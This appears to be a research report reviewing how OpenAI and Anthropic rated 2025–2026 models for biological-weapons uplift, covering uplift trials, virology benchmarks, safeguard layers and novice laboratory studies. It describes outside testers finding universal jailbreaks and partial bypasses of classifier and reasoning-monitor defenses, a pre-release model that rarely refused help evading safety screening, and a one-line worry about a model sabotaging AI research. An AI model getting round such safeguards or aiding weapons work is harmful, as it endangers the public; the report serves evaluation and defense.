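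OpenAI ran a trial with novices, who were contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous biological agents, one using ordinary online resources and the other using those resources plus ChatGPT agent. On the quiz about a toxin, participants averaged 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the quiz about a bacterium, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI tested whether the gains exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, which it had defined in advance as a large effect, and found no evidence that they did (p-values of 0.95 and 0.99).

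Values so close to 1 are fairly good evidence that the true effects were smaller than that benchmark, though they could still have been moderate. A 95% confidence interval for the gain on the toxin quiz, calculated from OpenAI's figures, runs from about −3 to +15 points, and a 15-point gain would raise the unaided score by a third.

The trial is even less informative about the rating because, as in RAND's trial, participants used a product with its safeguards on. OpenAI correctly presented it as a test of those safeguards. Testing whether the underlying model had crossed the High threshold would have required giving the same quiz to participants using the unrestricted version, and OpenAI reported no such trial.

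### What the rating switched on

OpenAI designed the safeguards that High requires on the assumption that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice. It described several layers of protection:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical instructions on biology that could serve either good or bad ends.
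- A fast filter picks out every conversation about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer. The two cover all of the agent's traffic, including its use of outside tools.
- Automated systems and human reviewers look for suspicious accounts. OpenAI bans users who seek help with a biological threat, and in extreme cases may tell the police.
- Tighter security protects the unrestricted version from theft, and a bounty program pays researchers who find ways around the safeguards.

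None of these layers was reliable alone. The trained model gave safe answers to 88% of difficult prompts from biologists trying to defeat it, compared with 78% for o4-mini, which OpenAI had not rated High. The reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set. About a third of what it flagged was harmless, but OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to miss less of the dangerous material.

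The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many kinds of request, and OpenAI fixed them before release. FAR.AI, another outside tester, spent 40 hours and got through some of the defenses but never all of them. It warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so a single failure in that monitoring could matter a great deal. OpenAI accepted that someone might still find an unknown attack after launch and relied on bans and quick repairs to limit the damage.

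### GPT-5 and the case for readiness

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and treated its reasoning version as High too, but gave a different explanation. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of being able to help novices in the way the threshold describes, and that the rating was primarily to prepare for future updates. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as though it had crossed the threshold because small steps had accumulated.

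The scores support the more cautious description. GPT-5 did worse than o3 on tacit knowledge and worse than ChatGPT agent on ProtocolQA. SecureBio judged it broadly similar to o3. When SecureBio compared the released versions of GPT-5 and o3, GPT-5 scored higher on some question sets and lower on others, usually by a few points at most. Both models scored well above human experts wherever SecureBio had a human score.

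OpenAI also introduced a new test, TroubleshootingBench, to avoid the problem of leaked answers. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, changed any that came from publications, and wrote three questions about each. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. GPT-5 scored highest, one percentage point above o3. That gap is less than two of the 156 questions, which is too small to count as progress.

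The GPT-5 card makes the July decision easier to understand. By the summer of 2025, a High rating meant that OpenAI could no longer rule out serious help to novices and had its safeguards in place. It did not reliably show that the latest model was more dangerous than the one before. This is a good outcome for a public that wants safeguards early, but the rating gives at best a rough upper limit to anyone trying to date the arrival of a capability.

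### Biology ratings in 2026

OpenAI has kept its later flagship models at High in biology. It gave that rating to GPT-5.5, and in July 2026 it wrote that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High. It used the same wording for the updated versions in August, when it gave ChatGPT's free users a new default model. Notebookcheck reported a High rating for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on 17 November.

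In at least one case, OpenAI has stopped presenting the rating as a precaution. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 trained further for biology and medical research. In the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), OpenAI wrote that the model's biology evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical, and it omitted the 2025 disclaimer about lacking definitive evidence. The card still uses the older phrase "treating this launch as High" elsewhere, so the change in wording may be less deliberate than it looks.

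OpenAI based its more strongly worded conclusion on the same kind of evidence as before. It used ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, the tacit-knowledge and virology questions, and two new tests of protein and DNA design, none of which is a trial with novices.

The new design tests are more relevant to Critical, the level that covers novel threats. In one, a model must pick the one protein in five that binds to its target. OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the point of concern, reasoning that biological projects take many steps, so a single step that usually fails is enough to hold back the whole project. In the other, a model competes with a simple, freely available program at designing DNA sequences. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's win rate was far below OpenAI's 80% threshold.

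By November, OpenAI had separate tests for High and Critical biological capability, listed as two groups in the contents of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights several exploratory additions. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it tries to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from the end of October, still lists three older sets, ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and the virology questions.

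Outside testing suggests that biology scores have again changed little from one recent model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes relative to earlier models and no distinct step up. Its most important finding was that, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading safety screening, although the comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request, and versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

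Safeguards have also been uneven in other models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, while the best systems refused more than 90%. OpenAI safeguards GPT-Rosalind-5.5 mainly by limiting access to approved organizations. It trains the model to answer sophisticated biology questions and does not block suspicious answers in real time.

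## Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

Anthropic made a similar decision eight weeks before OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, although it had "not determined" that the model needed them. Since at least early 2024, Anthropic had been testing whether Claude could help with biological weapons. Before releasing Opus 4, it had also published an estimate of how much uplift would be dangerous, which OpenAI lacked.

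### From Claude 3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, published in March 2024, people using Claude 3 without its safeguards answered harmful biology questions slightly more accurately, and faster, than people using only Google. People using the model with its safeguards on did no better than the Google group. The gain in accuracy was below Anthropic's early warning mark of 25%, which was deliberately low so that reaching it would start a discussion among experts. Claude 3 also did worse than its predecessor on some biological design tests, which made Anthropic suspect that its testers had not drawn out the model's full ability.

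Anthropic kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet at ASL-2 in June 2024 and an upgraded version at the same level in October, but published no biology scores for either. It reported gains in biological knowledge and skills for the upgraded version, and concluded that it did not need ASL-3 safeguards "at this time".

The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, describes two trials that Anthropic ran, one with its own employees and one with outsiders hired through a contractor called Sepal. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy with biosecurity staff, graded the plans. The outsiders averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it, and the employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both trials, the average score with Claude was about 2.1 times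 the score without it.

Anthropic's risk modeling suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. Those thresholds were meant for a realistic trial that included laboratory work and obtaining materials, but Anthropic also applied them to a writing exercise as a precaution. One employee using Claude scored 91%, but every plan still contained a mistake that would have made it fail.

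Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds, but saw a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". OpenAI published its own "on the cusp" warning in the same month.

### Preparing before the tests

Soon after that launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and that it expected to need practice because the first version would have faults.

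The ASL-3 label on Opus 4 is weaker evidence about the model than it appears, because Anthropic would probably have released it with the same protections if its scores had been somewhat lower. But the test results ruled out releasing it under ASL-2, because Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, as its policy requires. Anthropic reserved the right to return the model to ASL-2 if further study showed that it had not crossed the threshold.

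### The acquisition trial

For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic hired groups of 8 to 10 people through Sepal and another contractor, Mercor. They had up to two days to write an acquisition plan, and Deloitte again graded the plans. The group with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, while the group that also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

That ratio is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3. It was right to, because the trial could not show that the true uplift was below 2.8. If the ±13 points Anthropic reports for both averages are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors or confidence limits, the interval is wider.

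The upper mark, an uplift of 5, was unreachable in this trial. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a group that wrote perfect plans could reach only 4 times that score. Anthropic's second mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, makes sense only as an average score of 80%, the level it had set in February as a sign of ASL-3 capability. A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%. With this control group, acceptable and alarming scores were therefore ten percentage points apart, less than the margin of error on either average.

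Deloitte also updated its grading rubric between trials, which lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured uplift from 2.1 to 1.53. The step up to Opus 4 looks modest against the original figure and large against the revised one. The revised comparison is more consistent, but the new rubric alone removed about a quarter of the earlier uplift, which is a reason not to read much into the second decimal place.

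The trial clearly shows that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, as the 38-point gain is about six times its standard error under the same assumptions as before. RAND's teams had gained nothing measurable from chatbots in 2023. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the difference to better models, but RAND had also left its chatbots' safeguards on. Every participant in Anthropic's trial still made at least one critical error, though those with Claude 4 models made far fewer.

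Such trials were rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running one, although OpenAI had run trials with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Experts, virology tasks and knowledge questions

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They judged that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of Anthropic's other outside testers reported that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

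Anthropic gave Opus 4 two long virology tasks in which it had to use software tools to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. A score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 capability, and a score above 80% would count as evidence for it. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second. Both scores are generous, because the model had five attempts and the 83% is the best of them. Most of the gain over earlier models came from the part of the task on designing genetic sequences.

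The knowledge tests showed almost no progress. Anthropic would have been concerned if a model beat experts with doctorates on 27 of Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Every recent Claude model beat the experts' average of 22.1% on the hardest format of SecureBio's virology questions, so Anthropic treated the set as saturated. The set could no longer show that a model was below expert level, but it could still be used to compare models, because a score of 22.1% leaves plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most published multiple-choice tests in this field had saturated quickly but counted this one as an exception.

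| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial, uplift | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a concern | 2.1, later regraded to 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
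| SecureBio virology questions | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above, but below 3.7 Sonnet | Slightly above 3.7 Sonnet |
| Laboratory question sets at human level | All four | Fewer than Opus 4 | Approaching | Three of four |

The virology scores are not comparable over time because the tasks changed. In February, Anthropic reported 69.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an earlier version. That is higher than Sonnet 4's score on either task in May, yet Anthropic found Sonnet 4 slightly better than 3.7 on the new versions.

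The evidence for the decision therefore came mainly from the acquisition trial, the virology tasks and expert opinion. All of it concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own. The US National Nuclear Security Administration checked for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic did not publish the results.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, on the same day without the new protections. The trial group that used it averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70. On the assumptions above, the confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below 2.8. Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

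The case that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 has weak points. Trial participants used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic believed was probably less capable than the one it released. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, a range that requires further evaluation under Anthropic's own rule. Anthropic correctly described those scores as below its threshold for ruling ASL-3 in, but under its policy the question is whether ASL-3 can be ruled out. Anthropic planned more testing after release and did not expect its conclusion to change.

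Critics doubted that Anthropic knew enough to clear Sonnet 4, or other companies' models of similar strength. The ranking of the two models is well supported, but the claim that Sonnet 4 was comfortably below the threshold rests mostly on the trial and on the model's similarity to a predecessor that had passed three months earlier with a warning.

### What ASL-3 added

Anthropic assumed, as OpenAI did, that an attacker would need a model's help for weeks or months. Its ASL-3 safeguards therefore mainly target universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's defenses. Separate AI models, called Constitutional Classifiers, scan users' messages and Claude's responses and block a narrow range of weapons content in real time. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Slower systems review conversations afterwards, a bounty program pays people who find jailbreaks,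 and vetted organizations can get exemptions for legitimate research.

To protect the model's weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and limits on outgoing data that make it hard to copy such large files unnoticed. Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to theft by national governments. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's bounty program had found one universal jailbreak, which the company fixed after paying its finder $25,000.

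### Two changes to the policy

Anthropic changed its rules twice in the eight weeks before the release. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, the level after ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3, but it dropped that promise on 31 March 2025. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that the rule added needless complexity because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic promised instead to review all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Critics pointed out that the purpose of the 2023 promise was to have the next warning signs in place before they were needed.

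Part of that purpose survived, because the March revision added the CBRN-4 threshold for state weapons programs, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against it and found the model far below. However, Anthropic described its work on this threat as preliminary and had not yet set out the safeguards that CBRN-4 would require. It also publicized the change poorly. It recorded the dropped promise in the changelog, but in the summary on its website it called the revision minor and mentioned only the additions.

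The second change, which Anthropic also called a minor revision, came on 14 May, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers, including Anthropic's own staff, from stealing a model's weights. It previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes every insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, along with anyone a government has compromised.

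Anthropic argued that theft of the model's weights matters little for the danger CBRN-3 is meant to capture, which is large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to that than a stolen copy. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them from the security standard hardly changes the risk. The same standard also applies at a threshold for automating AI research, where the main worry is sabotage by the model itself.

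Critics gave several reasons to doubt this:

- Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could request access. If most technical staff could, the exclusion was large.
- Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, and the standard still covers criminal groups.
- People may steal a valuable model for commercial reasons, after which it could spread to anyone.
- The timing suggested that Anthropic might not have met the old standard when it found that Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

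No public evidence shows that Anthropic broke its policy. It may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or it may have finished its capability decision after the revision. Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for biology. A jailbreak that anyone can copy reaches more would-be attackers than a theft by one employee, although a stolen model has no classifiers and nobody can patch it. The argument is weaker for AI research, since a rival that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own work.

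The timing is harder to defend. A public safety policy is useful partly because outsiders can object before the company acts on it, and eight days left them almost no time to do so. A late revision can still be an honest improvement, because a company learns more about a risk as it approaches a threshold. Anthropic published both versions and its reasons, which is how critics found the change.

### What Anthropic concluded later

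Anthropic never announced whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In September 2025 it still called the activation a precaution and applied the classifiers only to the Claude Opus 4 family. Its logged policy updates up to May 2026 contain no ruling on the model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its February 2026 review of the old policy, Anthropic judged that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible but did not address whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

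It would have been difficult to settle whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The summary of the 2025 policy sets the threshold at help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the definition in its appendix says "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that helps only with planning an acquisition could meet the second definition but not the first. The appendix also assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year, and a two-day trial doesn't come close to matching those conditions. Once Anthropic had released stronger models under the same protections, the answer no longer affected what it had to do.

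The 2026 policy calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. Anthropic promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections on models that reach either threshold, whatever its competitors do, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI.

Anthropic (2026) treats its newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Protections that only the largest Claude model had in May 2025 now cover Haiku 5.5, the small, fast model released in October 2026 and the cheapest in the current generation. Anthropic evaluated Haiku 5.5 only with automated tests, without experts or human trials. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm.

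The designation has remained a precaution. In the mid-2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but stressed that this judgment was uncertain. Anthropic still released the model with the CB-1 protections.

The harder judgments now concern CB-2. Anthropic revised that threshold on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", two days before it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which introduced an automated test of RNA sequence design. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found no newer automated test for CB-2 and noted that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on evaluations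 by people.

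## Whether high biology scores mean real help in the laboratory

The 2025 biology ratings relied partly on models outscoring specialists on written questions, but the thresholds concern what a novice could do with a model's help. In trials published by early 2026, novices gained a lot from AI on computer tasks but much less, if anything, in laboratory work.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio's virology questions, which come from the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a version in which 172 of the 279 questions require interpreting an image. Epoch AI considered the test much more informative about biological risk than other published sets,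 because its questions target practical knowledge that people cannot look up online.

Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the solver must pick out all the true ones to get credit (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A random guess would succeed one time in 16 on the shortest questions and about one time in a thousand on the longest. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. The 40% expert baseline in OpenAI's earlier system cards came from an easier format. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026).

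A virologist who scores 22% can still run successful experiments, because scientists can ask colleagues and try again when their first idea fails. Experts also wrote the questions in technical language that a beginner might not use, so a high score is stronger evidence that a model can advise a competent scientist than that it can help a novice.

### Novices working on paper and on screen

The UK AI Security Institute reported on a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery (producing live virus from genetic material) using either AI or only the internet. The odds ratio was 4.7, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

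If 20% of people succeed without AI, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of about 54%. With the same starting rate, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to 41% and 66%. In this example, people with AI are 2.7 times as likely to succeed, even though their odds are 4.7 times as high.

The institute's trends report gives neither the actual success rates nor the number of participants. The interval suggests a fairly large study, though, because a simple comparison with one protocol per person would need at least about 130 people in each group to produce an interval that narrow. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

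Zhang and colleagues, including researchers from SecureBio and from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published more detail. They recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one longer task, with or without AI. The most demanding tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

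Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the misleading wording.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also outscored experts on a set of questions about human pathogens, but on molecular biology experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

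AI did not help on a long virology design task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers gave both groups the published paper the task was based on, so the models could not help by finding it. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

The study has two main weaknesses as evidence about ordinary novices. Only ten people answered the question sets, and although each answered many questions, their habits may not be typical. Some of the 57 participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which would have helped them use the AI more effectively.

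Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safeguards hardly hindered the participants, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. That figure probably overstates how easily novices got answers, since it would include anyone who ran into a refusal and did not mention it.

### Novices in the laboratory

Two tiny pilots tested novices on physical laboratory work before anyone ran a large trial. In 2024, Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory protocols to carry out, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. It saw no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the other pilot, in which Los Alamos National Laboratory asked employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a test protein.

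*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

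Participants worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

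Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

People with AI did better on parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant (p = 0.025) among people who attended nearly every session, but the researchers ran several comparisons, so one result at that level is weak evidence. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

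Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account for general readers, concludes that the trial gives some confidence that AI had no large effect.

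This result surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 8% and 16%. At least in this case, laboratory experts overestimated what beginners could do, both alone and with AI.

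The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, funded the trial. Both had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. Active Site registered its main measure of success before the work began, which made it harder to choose one that suited the results afterwards.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Work | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
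|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Not given | Writing a laboratory protocol | Not given | Not given | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer-based biology tasks | About 5% | Just over 17% | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | About 0.78 (0.2 to 3.0), calculated from the counts |

Small numbers explain some of the gap. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. They calculated that the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had truly doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which could matter a lot if many people were trying.

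Still, chance probably does not fully explain the gap between the laboratory trial and the computer study. If AI had the same effect on the odds in both, a gap this wide would arise only about 2% of the time.

Success in the laboratory trial was also harder to achieve than a high score on a question set. Each correct answer on a question set counts, but a trial participant who grew healthy cells and assembled the right DNA still counted as a failure if they did not produce the virus. Much of the skill the trial required was physical or visual, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

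Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give good reasons to doubt the explanation that the models had the right knowledge and the novices lacked the manual skill to apply it. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work on that task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer.

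The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 used a correct combination in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable assembly method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded at the physical stage, or 41%. The rate would be 21% if all 56 were counted as having started with a workable plan.

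The others would probably have achieved less than that 41% even if they had chosen correctly, since people who did choose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the finding weakens the claim that physical skill was the main barrier, because the models often gave wrong advice on a problem that needed no physical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

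Participants in both the computer study and the laboratory trial could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain why the two results disagreed. It does limit what either result can show about the models of 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a study as future work.

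The effect of how people used the models is harder to assess. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not detectably more successful at growing cells. In the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory studies, by contrast, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Success may also have led to more use, because someone whose experiment is going well has more reason to keep asking questions.

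Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. The novices therefore sometimes rejected good advice or failed to get it, and more practiced users could have gained more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed AI's effect on the cell-growing task, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the study had little chance of detecting such a difference.

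### Do the developers' tests measure weapons risk?

Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' biology tests in June 2025 and concluded that they did not give strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Question sets don't test physical skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, which skeptics consider the main obstacles. Developers also published so little about their private tests that outsiders mostly had to take the results on trust. For example, Epoch AI could not tell where Anthropic's uplift thresholds came from or what range of scores was possible.

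*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommends against relying on, or mandating, assessments that lack a sound theory of how AI would lead to physical harm, and calls for properly controlled experiments in realistic conditions. The laboratory trial supports these critics, since models that outscored most virologists on written questions gave novices no measurable advantage in completing the core tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, acknowledges part of the problem. It introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

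The main reply to criticism of the tests is that a developer can make a precautionary designation without proof of danger if it can no longer rule the danger out. For this reason, Epoch AI thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its ASL-3 protections, even though it had criticized the tests.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift trials are the strongest evidence but argues that question sets are still important. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so society should not rely on lack of experience for protection. The laboratory trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to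 be hard for beginners, but only 6.6% completed all three core tasks.

The argument that risk "cannot be excluded" is sound, but it means that once models have passed the question sets, only a more realistic test can justify lifting a precaution. METR reports that the laboratory trial needed four dedicated people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, although a trial does not have to be repeated for every model. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each release.

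### What the trials imply for the 2025 decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI made their decisions in May and July 2025, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. To wait for the result, each company would have had to hold its model back for at least seven months. Neither decision was premature by the standard of METR, whose account comes from one of the researchers behind the trial. METR thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop and improve with use.

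The trials do not establish whether the models had actually crossed the thresholds, but the laboratory evidence suggests that Claude Opus 4 had not. Participants could use the model from the first day, and even the upper ends of the trial's intervals, at about 2.6, are below Anthropic's 2.8-fold limit for acceptable uplift.

But that mark also covered obtaining materials, which Active Site supplied. Anthropic's own 2.53-fold uplift was in planning how to acquire a weapon, so the two studies measured different parts of the problem. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because novices will probably get better at using AI.

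The trial provides less evidence about OpenAI's ratings. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. OpenAI also gave no danger level to compare the result with, so even a precise result could not have shown whether either model should be rated High.

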